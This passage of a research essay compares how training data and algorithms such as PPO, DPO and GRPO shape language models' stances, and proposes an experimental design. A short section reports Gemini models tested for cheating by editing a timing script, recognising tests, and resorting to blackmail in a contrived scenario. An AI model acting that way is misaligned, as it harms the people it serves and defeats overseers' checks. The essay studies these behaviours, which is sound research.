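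For filtering, Liu and colleagues use the version without the sampling effect. They train for a window of up to five rounds, score all the examples, and remove the most harmful ones, then return to the start of the window and retrain on the rest. The retraining is itself a replay, because the retrained policy doesn't generate new data until the next window. Across six control tasks, the method needed 43% fewer new samples on average than standard PPO. When they trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to be less toxic, the method was more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as the single-round filter.

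The methods therefore answer different questions:

| Method | Treatment of later data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Kept as recorded | How would training on this log have ended without the comparison? |
| Recollection | Generated afresh by the altered model | How would the run have ended, on average, without the comparison? |
| Hu and colleagues | Ignored after the current round | Which records in this batch pushed the model towards or away from a behaviour? |
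| RL-IF with the sampling effect | Adjusted by an estimate | Roughly what would recollection show? |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | Kept as recorded | Roughly what would replay show? |

### Do attribution methods find the right answers?

A method that speeds up training may still be unable to find the answers responsible for a particular behaviour. To test whether a method can find them, Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on ten examples first taught the model to associate the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps. During the first 200, a randomly chosen half of the sampled answers received a large bonus if they contained QZXBT.

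In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The rewarded answers were therefore a cause of the behaviour, and a good attribution method should have found them.

Among the training steps in which the model learned something, standard gradient methods, including a version of TracIn, did no better than chance at finding the answers that had earned the bonus. Across all steps, they scored four to five times better than chance, but ranking steps by gradient size alone worked about as well. This is because the bonus made rewards unequal within groups, so more groups contributed to GRPO's updates and the gradients were larger.

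Nautiyal then scored individual answers, using new samples from a saved checkpoint because the original log didn't include the texts. After a correction for each answer's probability under the model, one gradient method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 with the three seeds, where 0.5 is chance. Drawing another set of answers from the second seed's model reduced the score from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer distinguishable from chance, so a single test could have supported either conclusion.

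The gradient from the QZXBT tokens alone did point consistently towards the behaviour with all three seeds. This might help trace behaviours that depend on particular words. Frankness would be harder to trace, because it can appear anywhere in an answer and in many wordings.

Direct retraining would avoid these estimation problems, but its results vary by chance from run to run. With identical settings, Nautiyal's three models produced QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With that much variation, reliably detecting an effect of five points would take about 560 runs with the example and 560 without it. One comparison out of 10,000 will usually have a much smaller effect, which would take many more runs to detect.

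### The same data can have a different value under another algorithm

An example's influence also depends on the algorithm that learns from it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control*, studied this with 50 recorded trajectories from a simple control problem. Because the set was fixed, changes in later data could not affect the result. They measured each trajectory's Shapley value, which is its average contribution when trajectories join the training set in random order:

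$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of trajectories that came before $i$, and $v$ is the performance of a controller trained on the set. This measures what a trajectory adds to training sets of many sizes, whereas leave-one-out measures only what the trajectory adds to the full set.

Under REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, trajectories that contained more information about the system were worth less, with a correlation of −0.38 between information and worth. Li and colleagues explain that informative trajectories gave less noisy gradients, while noise helped this algorithm escape from poor solutions. When they rescaled the inputs to even out the noise, the correlation became +0.29.

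Shapley values were also a poor guide to which trajectories to delete. Removing the 20% with the lowest values reduced the final return from about −16,000 to −222,000. Removing the 20% with the lowest leave-one-out scores reduced it to −49,000, still worse than the −37,000 from removing trajectories at random.

An example's influence also depends on the optimiser, even when the loss and data are the same. Most attribution methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales each parameter's step according to that parameter's past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues) found that scores based on plain gradient descent had a correlation of only about 0.11 with examples' true contributions under Adam.

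How much the same judgement influences the model's frankness also depends on which preference-training algorithm the developers chose. Once a model favours the winner of a frank-versus-vague pair by a margin of 2 in DPO's implied reward, DPO gives the pair only about a quarter of its original weight, while GRPO with a group of two still gives it full weight.

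## What do experiments on values show about data and algorithm?

A whole dataset, like a single comparison, can have different effects under different algorithms. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this on political and moral stances. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, put them through three kinds of preference training, and measured their stances throughout.

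The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At each checkpoint the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these estimates gives the shares of support, opposition and neutrality for each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 25,000 of the answers again and chose the same label as GPT-4o 93% of the time.

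### Fine-tuning moved stances first

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances a lot, and early in training. Bhatia and colleagues trained the 3B Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by only 0.01 and the supportive share rose by 0.15.

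These results match the contents of the two datasets. About 72% of the WildChat conversations on the 11 topics were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The people who built the datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and were not trying to promote a particular view on immigration.

Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO or SimPO (which has no reference policy) then moved stances much less. On abortion, for example, no stance changed by more than 0.13 on UltraFeedback under any of the three algorithms. But support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, so Bhatia and colleagues' description of the drift as minimal or absent is too strong for some topics.

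The researchers attribute the small changes during preference training to the answer pairs. In both datasets, the winning and losing answers usually take nearly the same stance and differ in style or tone, which would limit any algorithm trained on them. However, the learning rate for fine-tuning was twice that for DPO and 40 times that for PPO and SimPO, so larger updates may explain part of fine-tuning's larger effect.

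### The same comparisons under three algorithms

To remove the limit, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They always labeled the supporting answer as preferred in the support condition and reversed the labels in the oppose condition.

PPO hardly changed the stance on immigration of the 3B Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat. Support changed by 0.00 in the support condition. In the oppose condition, support fell by 0.02 and opposition rose by 0.08. DPO raised support by 0.53 in the support condition and opposition by 0.46 in the oppose condition. (The paper's text gives 0.46 as a change in support, but its full results show that it is the change in opposition.) SimPO raised support by 0.15 and opposition by 0.02 in the same two conditions.

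The pattern is similar across topics. The last two columns below average the change in the rewarded stance over all 11.

| Method | Answers it trained on | Tie to the starting model | Learning rate | Support condition | Oppose condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Its own, scored by a reward model | KL penalty | 0.0000005 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| DPO | The stored pairs | Reference policy in the loss | 0.00001 | +0.42 | +0.49 |
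| SimPO | The stored pairs | None | 0.0000005 | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance that is already common in the model's answers but moves the model only partway towards a rare one. Their results for Qwen 3 4B fit this conclusion, with average changes of 0.44 for support and 0.23 for opposition. The Llama results don't fit it, since DPO raised opposition to abortion by 0.90, although fewer than a tenth of the starting model's answers had opposed it.

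Their explanation is that DPO's gradient is strongest when the starting model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. But at the first step, DPO gives every pair the same weight, however likely the preferred answer was.

### What differed between PPO and DPO?

Bhatia and colleagues say that different algorithms led to different values even with the same preference data, a file of 9,453 comparisons. DPO trained the model on the answers in that file. PPO used the file only to train a reward model, and then trained the policy on answers it had written itself. The loss, the judge and the source of the answers all differed between the two, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

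The learning rate also differed, and was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO. SimPO helps separate these factors because it used PPO's learning rate but trained on stored pairs, as DPO did. In the oppose condition, SimPO changed the model's stance as little as PPO did, even though it had no KL penalty and didn't train on the model's own samples. So neither is needed to explain a small change in stance. In the support condition, SimPO raised support by 0.17 on average, while PPO didn't raise it at all. The learning rate may not explain that difference, since it was the same for both, but different losses can still produce updates of different sizes at the same learning rate.

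### Did the KL penalty hold PPO back?

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty. When they varied the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ on three topics, the model's stances stayed close to the starting model's with a large $\beta$ and moved further with a smaller one. So the penalty restrains the model, but it is less clear that it explains why the stances barely changed at their usual $\beta$ of 0.05.

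At the optimum of the penalised objective, the odds of a stance grow by a factor of $\exp(\text{reward gap}/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a reward gap of 1, that factor is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Suppose opposition to immigration started at 5% and the penalty alone stopped it at 13%, a rise of the size that PPO produced. The reward gap would then be only

$$0.05 \times \left(\log\frac{0.13}{0.87} - \log\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right) \approx 0.05$$

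A judge with such a small gap would prefer the stance 51% of the time. That seems unlikely for a reward model trained on pairs that contrast so clearly, at least when it compares an opposing answer with a supporting one.

The penalty also has no effect at the start of a run, when the policy and its reference are identical, so it can limit how far a model moves but doesn't easily explain why the model barely moved.

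Bhatia and colleagues' own results on UltraFeedback also suggest that the KL penalty alone doesn't explain why PPO changed values so little on the synthetic pairs. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 on UltraFeedback, but by only 0.05 on the synthetic pairs that rewarded support directly. The UltraFeedback run was longer, with more than six times as many prompts, but the penalty evidently allowed a larger change. Chen and colleagues also found that GRPO stayed close to its starting point in most settings even without a KL penalty.

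Bhatia and colleagues' account of $\beta$ in DPO has a separate problem. PPO and DPO share an objective, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also explains, so a smaller $\beta$ should let the model move further from the reference policy in both. Yet Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller $\beta$ led to less drift in DPO, and they say this is because the model stays closer to the reference policy.

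DPO's formula implies that a smaller $\beta$ allows more drift. To widen the implied reward gap between two answers by 1, DPO has to change their log-odds by $1/\beta$, which is 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 at $\beta = 0.01$. The measurement of less drift at a small $\beta$ could still be correct for a short run. DPO's gradient includes $\beta$ as a factor, so a small $\beta$ can slow learning, and three passes through the synthetic pairs took only about 890 updates. But an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales its steps, would cancel most of that effect. Either way, the measurement isn't evidence that a small $\beta$ constrains the model more.

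### Did the model seldom write the rewarded stance?

Another possible explanation is that PPO had few examples of the rewarded stance to reinforce. This is an inference from how PPO works, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't test it. If the synthetic prompts were spread evenly over the 11 topics, PPO sampled about 2,600 answers per topic. A stance that the model took 2% of the time would have appeared in only about 50 of those answers. DPO had an example of the rewarded stance in every pair, regardless of what the model tended to write.

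We can estimate roughly how common some stances were at the start from the published changes. In the Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, DPO lowered the neutral share on abortion by 0.86 in one condition and the supporting share by 0.05 in the other. Those shares must have started at least that high, so opposition started at no more than 0.09. When the reward favoured opposition, PPO raised its share by only 0.01.

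The results were very different for models fine-tuned on Alpaca. DPO lowered opposition to abortion by 0.17 in the support condition, so opposition must have started at 0.17 or more. PPO raised it by 0.35 in the oppose condition. Averaged over the 11 topics, PPO raised opposition by 0.36, compared with 0.27 for DPO. The synthetic pairs and PPO's standard settings, including the KL penalty, were the same as before. So PPO can change stances, and how much it changes them depends heavily on the starting model.

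The paper reports identical changes for the Alpaca versions of Llama 3B and Qwen 4B. At least one set of figures is probably a mistake, and it isn't clear which model the numbers describe.

Climate change is harder to explain this way. By the same reasoning, the WildChat model must have started with at least 0.40 support for climate action and at least 0.41 neutral. PPO therefore had plenty of answers of both kinds to learn from, unless the model took the same stance nearly every time it answered a given question. Scarcity can't explain why support rose by only 0.05 when the reward favoured it.

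The reward model might explain the climate results. It was trained on pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, so its training data contained little or no evidence about neutral answers. It might have scored a careful neutral answer as highly as a supportive one, in which case moving from neutral to supportive answers would not have increased the reward during PPO. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback would have been more likely to give refusals and evasive replies low scores, which could be why support for climate action rose more in that run. This explanation is also an inference, but it fits the results better than the KL penalty or scarce samples do.

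### A comparison without a KL penalty or a reward model

Liu and colleagues' experiments with opinion surveys come closest to directly comparing stances after offline and online training. Their GRPO runs had no KL penalty and used the same learning rate as their DPO runs. They replaced the reward model with a simple rule. For each group of eight answers, they picked either the Democratic or the Republican majority answer as the target, with probabilities that matched the chosen mixture, and rewarded only the answers that selected it.

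The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B ended up after a final stage of DPO or GRPO. "Neutral" means the model agreed with each party on 40% to 60% of the questions where it agreed with either.

| Model before the final stage | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Republican | Republican with up to 60% Democratic data, neutral at 70%, Democratic from 80% | Republican with every mixture, even 100% Democratic |
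| Neutral | Follows the majority in the data | Follows the majority in the data |
| Almost fully Democratic | Republican with up to 30% Democratic data, Democratic from 40% | Neutral with up to 20% Democratic data, Democratic from 30% |

When the model started out neutral, DPO and GRPO led it to the same side every time. When it started out one-sided, DPO could reverse its stance but GRPO could not. There was no KL penalty, so that can't explain the difference.

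A plausible reason is that the model rarely samples a Democratic answer during training. Suppose the fully Republican model would choose the Democratic option once in 1,000 answers. Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which would lower this to about once in 19,000. Three passes through 2,500 prompts make 7,500 groups of eight answers, and only about three of those groups would contain a Democratic answer. Nearly all the others would lead to no update. DPO doesn't face this problem, because each of its pairs contains both parties' answers.

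This supports the idea that the source of the answers matters, although the two methods' losses also differed. The evidence mainly concerns extreme starting points. In each of the three model families Liu and colleagues tested, at most two of the eleven starting models failed to reach neutrality under DPO or GRPO. The models also only had to choose a numbered option. A model writing freely could move towards another view gradually, for example by conceding a point, and training could reward those smaller steps.

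DPO and GRPO also differed in strength when they started from neutral models and shifted them in the same direction. Both exaggerated the majority view in the data, but DPO usually did so more. On the party questions, averaged over the mixtures that were neither balanced nor completely one-sided, DPO pushed Qwen3-8B-Base 17 percentage points beyond the imbalance in the data, compared with 2 for GRPO. The difference was smaller for Llama (18 and 11) and OLMo 2 (16 and 13).

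### Do later stages change commercial models much?

In an informal research update in 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a result similar to Bhatia and colleagues' finding about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but in a far larger system. The team fine-tuned the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data, then compared them with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as RL.

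The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- choices in short scenarios that pose an ethical or safety dilemma, and signs that the model recognised them as tests
- unsafe answers to harmful requests, and needless refusals of harmless ones
- cheating on a programming task where a timing script that the model may not edit measures its speed
- unwanted behaviour in replies to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users.

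The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout, which the team had not expected. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They limit this claim to Gemini and warn that it may not hold for future versions. They think many of the behaviours flagged in the user data were false alarms by the automatic raters.

Scores may be similar after RL because RL can't change these behaviours, or because the later stages mostly rewarded correct code and mathematics, which gave the model little reason to change how it handles a dilemma. The update doesn't show which explanation is right.

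Sun, Conmy and Engels measured the values of the open model Olmo 3 7B Instruct after each stage of training in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. They used about 44,000 questions, each setting two values against each other, and ranked 265 values by how often the model's answers favoured them. Values related to safety rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

*Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the same work, reports that the ranking changed most during these two stages and least during RL, the only online stage. It suggests that RL had little effect because all its rewards came from automatic checks, but Olmo 3's developers had a language model judge the answers that no automatic check could mark. The stages differed in both data and algorithm, so the results don't show that online training caused RL's small effect.

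The DPO result also limits how far Bhatia and colleagues' finding generalizes to other preference training. Olmo's stored pairs changed the ranking of its values substantially, while UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF changed most stances only a little. Each of Olmo's pairs combined a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, so the two answers may have differed more in the values they expressed than those in the other two datasets. The two studies also measured different things. A model can become more likely to comply with risky requests, and so rank safety lower, without changing its stance on immigration.

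Sun, Conmy and Engels could forecast the effect of DPO on a model's values without training it. For each pair of answers, they compared the model's internal activations on the winner and the loser, and measured how closely the difference matched each value. Averaged over the dataset, these scores predicted which values would rise or fall with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect). Much of the signal may reflect one broad tendency, how readily the model refuses requests. The method needs the comparisons in advance, so it can't forecast the effect of online runs.

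### Who wrote the fine-tuning data?

If SFT sets most of a model's values, a developer might expect to remove an unwanted trait by filtering the SFT data. Google DeepMind's team found that this often works poorly, and looked for the reason in a follow-up update. They studied three traits that Gemini models had after SFT:

- expressing distress when a user repeatedly says that an answer is wrong
- doubting that the year is really 2026
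- resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

One experiment trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. When trained on the answers in Olmo's own dataset, which two other reasoning models had written, the model largely lost its confusion about dates and its tendency to blackmail. It kept both when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. The prompts and training method were the same, so the difference came from the teacher, the model that wrote the answers. Distress, by contrast, depended little on the teacher but fell when the prompts changed.

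The team then looked for the prompts responsible for the confusion about dates. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two teachers' answers mentioned a date. The trained model was confused about dates when Gemini had answered those prompts and the other models had answered the rest, but not when the sources were reversed. However, the confusion remained when the team dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

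Filtering fails here because the remaining answers still reflect enough of the teacher's habits to bring the trait back. Replacing the answers works better because the model learns a different way to respond in exactly those situations.

The results are preliminary. In the blackmail comparison, Olmo almost never identified blackmail as an option after its own SFT, so the absence of blackmail may reflect limited ability.

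Liu and colleagues found that stances can also pass from teacher to student through data that doesn't mention them. They trained pairs of Llama-3.1-8B teachers to lean in opposite directions on opinion questions. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a test of general knowledge, common sense or school mathematics, and they trained smaller student models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the students differed in the same direction as their teachers, even when the students came from another model family.

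How strongly a teacher passed on its leaning also depended on the teacher's own training. The effect was strongest for teachers whose last stage was GRPO after SFT and weakest for those whose last stage was DPO after SFT, even though Liu and colleagues had chosen teachers with similar leanings.

When a model wrote the SFT data, tracing a value to SFT still leaves open how that teacher model got the value. Google DeepMind's team points out that once RL has given a teacher a behaviour, SFT can pass it on to later models fairly easily. A model trained only with SFT may therefore have some values that came from its teacher's online RL run.

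Bhatia and colleagues' WildChat models are probably an example. The models became neutral because most of the conversations were neutral, and 62% of a sample of 500 neutral conversations were refusals. Bhatia and colleagues trace those refusals to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and the comparisons it used to train the model to refuse are not in the WildChat dataset.

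## How could a study separate the inputs from the method?

In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, PPO and DPO differed in too many ways for us to tell which difference moved the models' stances. A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Even that might not support a claim such as "two thirds of this value came from the guidelines and one third from online training", because the shares can depend on which change comes first in the calculation.

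In an invented example, developers train four models from the same starting model. The judge follows either guidelines X, which don't mention frankness, or guidelines Y, which favour it. Training is either offline, on answers that the starting model wrote beforehand, or online. The table shows how often each finished model answers frankly about the friend's novel.

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
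| Guidelines X | 40% | 45% |
| Guidelines Y | 60% | 85% |

Frankness rises by 45 percentage points from X offline to Y online. If the guidelines change first, they account for 20 points (40% to 60%), and the switch to online training accounts for the other 25. If the switch to online training comes first, it accounts for 5 points (40% to 45%), and the guidelines account for the other 40. Both calculations are correct and use the same four models.

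They disagree because the two changes interact:

$$85 - 60 - 45 + 40 = 20$$

Switching to Guidelines Y adds 20 points on its own, and online training adds 5 on its own. Making both changes adds 45 points, which is 20 more than the two separate gains combined.

Averaging the two orders gives 30 points for the guidelines and 15 for the method. This is the Shapley value again, now applied to two changes instead of 50 trajectories, and it gives each change half of the interaction. It is a reasonable convention because the shares add up to the total and the rule treats both changes alike. But the four models' results don't require an equal split. Someone could instead credit all 20 points of the interaction to the guidelines, because online training achieves little without them.

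The shares also depend on the starting point of the comparison. Suppose the developers had previously used guidelines W, which mildly favour frankness and lead to 55% offline and 75% online. If the comparison starts from W offline, averaging attributes 7.5 of the 30 points to the guidelines and 22.5 to the method. The guidelines' share falls from two thirds to a quarter, although the final model is the same.

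This kind of interaction is likely because the feedback through mixed pairs exists only online, and guidelines that ignore frankness give that feedback little to amplify. In Liu and colleagues' opinion experiments, the method interacted with the starting model. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered for models that began one-sided but not for neutral ones.

### Inputs that an experimenter can set

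An experimenter can set the sampling rule (which model writes the answers, when, and at what temperature) just as they can set the prompts, the judge and its guidelines, the starting model, the loss, and the learning rate.

A developer can't set the comparisons in an online run this way, because they result from all these choices and from chance. Changing the sampling rule from offline to online therefore also changes the comparisons. A developer can train again on a saved log of the comparisons, but that replaces sampling from the current model with reading from a file.

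If "data" means the comparisons, the question "data or algorithm?" has no general answer, because it tries to divide credit between the algorithm and comparisons that the algorithm helped produce. Questions about the inputs do have answers, because they specify what changes, what stays the same and what the experimenter measures. In the example, with online training, the model is 40 points franker if the judge follows guidelines Y instead of X. With guidelines Y, online sampling adds 25 points.

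*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* makes a similar recommendation for tracing single comparisons. A question about influence is complete only once the researcher has specified what to change, how to treat later data and which result to measure. According to the paper, researchers in this area often disagree because they are studying different what-if questions, and seldom because of the quality of their estimates.

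In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang and colleagues show how to treat sampling as an input. Between offline and online training, their loss changes only in the distribution $\mu$ that supplies the answers. But the offline results came from a search over many training settings, while the online runs used one fixed set, which if anything favoured offline training. The judge also differed, since a smaller preference model labelled the online answers. The change of judge matters little for a study of win rates, but a study of values would need the same judge for offline and online answers.

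The algorithm affects the result because its sampling rule determines which comparisons the model learns from. In the experiment, the choice of rule made a difference of 5 points with guidelines X and 25 with Y. But this isn't a reason to give the algorithm all the credit, because the same reasoning would apply to the guidelines, which determined the winners, and to the starting model, which wrote the first answers. The rule "sample from the current model" also isn't biased towards any stance, since it was the same in the run that ended at 45% and the one that ended at 85%.

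The objection is stronger for values on which the judge has no preference. Suppose two online runs that differ only in their random seed end with 20% and 80% frank answers, while offline runs all end near 50%. Only the seed explains why one online run went down and the other up, but the sampling rule explains how they could end so far apart. In this case, switching to online training changes the spread of outcomes but not the average.

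### A design for small models

A feasible study would center on the two-by-two experiment above, using an open model with one to three billion parameters. All four cells use the same prompts, judge model, DPO loss, reference policy and learning rate. They should also use equal amounts of data, unlike Team A and Team B. For the offline cells, the starting model should write ten pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts, so that every run trains on 10,000 distinct comparisons. The judge can then label the same stored answers twice, once under each set of guidelines, so that the offline cells differ only in the verdicts.

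Repeating the study with a second starting model that is rarely frank would show whether the results depend on how common the stance is at first. It would also increase the number of cells from four to eight.

A study should run each cell with several seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos built five more training corpora to raise a disappointing benchmark score before they tested how much the score varied with the seed. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the benchmark's usual error bar of about 3.4 points either way, which covers only the choice of test questions. It is therefore sensible to repeat one cell several times before running the rest.

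That pilot gives an estimate of $\sigma$, the standard deviation between runs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two cells at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeds per cell must be at least about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

If $\sigma$ is 10 points, detecting a 20-point difference takes six seeds per cell. Detecting a 20-point interaction takes about twice as many, 11 per cell, because an interaction combines the errors of four cells instead of two. A 10-point interaction takes 42 seeds per cell, or 168 runs across the four cells, so a small study can detect only large interactions. If online runs vary more than offline ones, which is one of the open questions, the online cells will need more seeds.

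Another set of online runs should use a judge that picks winners at random, to show how far a stance moves when the model trains on its own answers and the judge has no preference. Kirouane and Petrocheilos included this type of control when they applied RL. The share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5% with real rewards but stayed flat with random ones.

#### Forks from a shared checkpoint

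Separate seeds show how much runs differ but not when they came apart. To find out, the experimenter can save an online run halfway, including the internal state of the optimiser, and continue it several times with new random draws. The forks have an identical past, and nothing that happens after the split can change it. The variance between finished models then divides into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{final}) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{final} \mid \text{checkpoint}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{final} \mid \text{checkpoint})\big]$$

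The variance across complete runs can be split into the part settled by the first half of training and the part added by later draws. Suppose complete runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, and runs forked from the same halfway checkpoint have one of 6. The variances are then 100 and 36, so the later draws added 36% of the variance and the first half settled the other 64%. This estimate would be rough with only a few checkpoints.

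Forks can also test whether early guidelines have a lasting effect. The experimenter takes a checkpoint trained under X, switches the judge to Y and trains for as long as a complete run. If the model ends well below the 85% that a model reaches when trained under Y from the start, the earlier training under X still affects it. A shorter fork couldn't show this, because the shortfall could come from having had less training under Y.

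#### Exchanging logs

The guidelines have a direct effect, through the verdicts, and an indirect effect, through the answers the changed model later writes. Exchanging logs can separate the two.

The experimenter should keep each run's answers but replace the verdicts. Swapping complete logs between two runs with the same starting model and loss would reveal nothing, because replaying a log in order reproduces the run that made it. The judge relabels the log of a Y run under guidelines X, and the starting model trains on the result in the original order. The log of an X run is relabeled under guidelines Y and used the same way. If training on the Y run's answers with X's verdicts produces about 45% frankness, the same as an ordinary X run, the verdicts explain the difference between the guidelines. If it produces 65%, the additional frank answers in the log had their own effect.

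The relabelled model soon differs from the one that wrote the answers, and this mismatch can itself change the outcome. To check for this, the experimenter can reverse an equal number of verdicts in pairs whose answers don't differ in frankness. If that also shifts the stance, the main result is partly due to the mismatch. The choice of loss also matters, because replays with GRPO's kind of baseline can collapse. If the study has two starting models, swapping their complete logs shows whether a model takes on the values of the model that wrote the answers or keeps some of its own.

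#### Measuring and paying for it

Throughout every run, the experimenter should ask the model the same held-out questions and record its stances, including some that neither set of guidelines mentions. A model other than the judge should classify the answers without being told which run they came from. The experimenter should choose the stances, the stopping point and the main comparison before training, so that nobody can later pick the checkpoint with the most striking result.

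The costs below assume 11 seeds per cell and one starting model.

| Part of the study | Explanation it can rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines crossed with sampling rule | Guidelines have the same effect online and offline | 22 online and 22 offline runs |
| Repeated seeds | The difference between two cells is luck | Included above, but responsible for most of the total |
| Coin-flip judge | The stance moved because of the judge | 11 online runs |
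| Three extra forks from each of four runs, at halfway | Early events settled the outcome, or had no part in it | Equivalent to 6 online runs |
| Relabelled logs, in both directions | Guidelines act only through the verdicts | 22 runs without new answers, and 220,000 new judgements |
| 500 test answers at each of ten checkpoints | The result depends on when training stopped | A quarter as many answers as an online run writes for training |

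The total is equivalent to 83 runs, 39 of them with fresh sampling. That is a lot for one paper but possible with small models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who worked with models of 21 to 36 billion parameters on a single machine with eight GPUs, could not run even 11 seeds per recipe. A laboratory short of money could drop the relabelled logs first, since the core experiment answers the main question without them, but it should not cut the number of seeds.

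The answers would hold for the guidelines, prompts and models in the study. Tang and colleagues found that the order of comparisons mattered less in larger models on some tasks. A few runs on a larger model would therefore be a useful check, even if they were too few to estimate the interaction there.

### What would others need to check the result?

A paper that publishes its prompts and its final models does not let others find out why the models differ. At a minimum, they would need:

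- the starting model, the reference policy and every change to either of them during training
- the judge's exact version, its full guidelines and its verdicts, including both verdicts if it saw each pair in both orders
- every sampled answer in order, as tokens and not just text, with its probability and the version of the model that wrote it
- the answers and prompts that a filter discarded, since these show where the model's answers no longer varied
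- seeds, software versions and hardware, because small numerical differences can grow
- any decision that people made during the run after looking at the model, such as adding prompts on a weak topic
- results for all the runs, including those that failed.

Storage is a small obstacle. A run with 20,000 answers of 300 tokens each produces a log of about 50 megabytes, even with a probability for every token. Checkpoints are larger, at around 100 gigabytes each for a model with eight billion parameters, including the optimiser's state, so researchers might keep only those from which they made forks. Privacy and trade secrets are harder to deal with, particularly if the prompts came from users. A developer could still let outside auditors examine the log and publish simple counts, such as the number of mixed pairs on a stance in each tenth of the run and how often each side won.

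### Do disclosure rules cover data that a model generates during its own training?

A European Union law and a California law require developers to publicly describe their training data. The EU law is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and California's concerns transparency about datasets in general. Neither law was written to explain a model's values, but the disclosures could still reveal whether a model trained on its own answers.

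The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should cover all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, and all sources and types of data. Answers from an online run fall within that general scope.

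The form's individual fields are less clear. Section 1.3 concerns the overall data "before the training of the model". An online run's answers don't exist at that point, and providers may leave "dynamic datasets" out of the size estimate. Section 2.5, on synthetic data, covers training on "the outputs of another AI model", with AI feedback in reinforcement learning as an example. Read literally, that includes an AI judge's verdicts but not the model's own answers. It is unclear whether an earlier checkpoint counts as another model.

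The wording can also be read more broadly. The notice elsewhere refers to synthetic data from AI models "including models owned by the providers", and the yes-or-no question in section 2.5 doesn't mention another model. Section 2.6 covers any data that fits nowhere else, and its examples include human-generated data from reinforcement learning. Human verdicts therefore belong there, and a model's own answers arguably do too if section 2.5 excludes them. So the notice probably covers self-generated data, but a provider could leave it out and defend the omission.

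Even under the broad reading, providers would disclose little, because a short description would be enough. They need not reveal the exact mix of their data, and there is no field for the judge's guidelines, the number of comparisons or their order.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, along with unnamed specialised models. It doesn't mention answers that Astra wrote during its own training, so it is unclear whether there were any. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the open Apertus 1.5 models, has only a tick next to "yes" in its entry on synthetic data, though the institute publishes code for preparing its post-training data. Anthropic publishes some information outside its summary. Its *Model training notice*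 explains in general terms that a model writes several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them. But according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment by a research group at Trinity College Dublin, the summary for that model does not list the models that generated its synthetic data.

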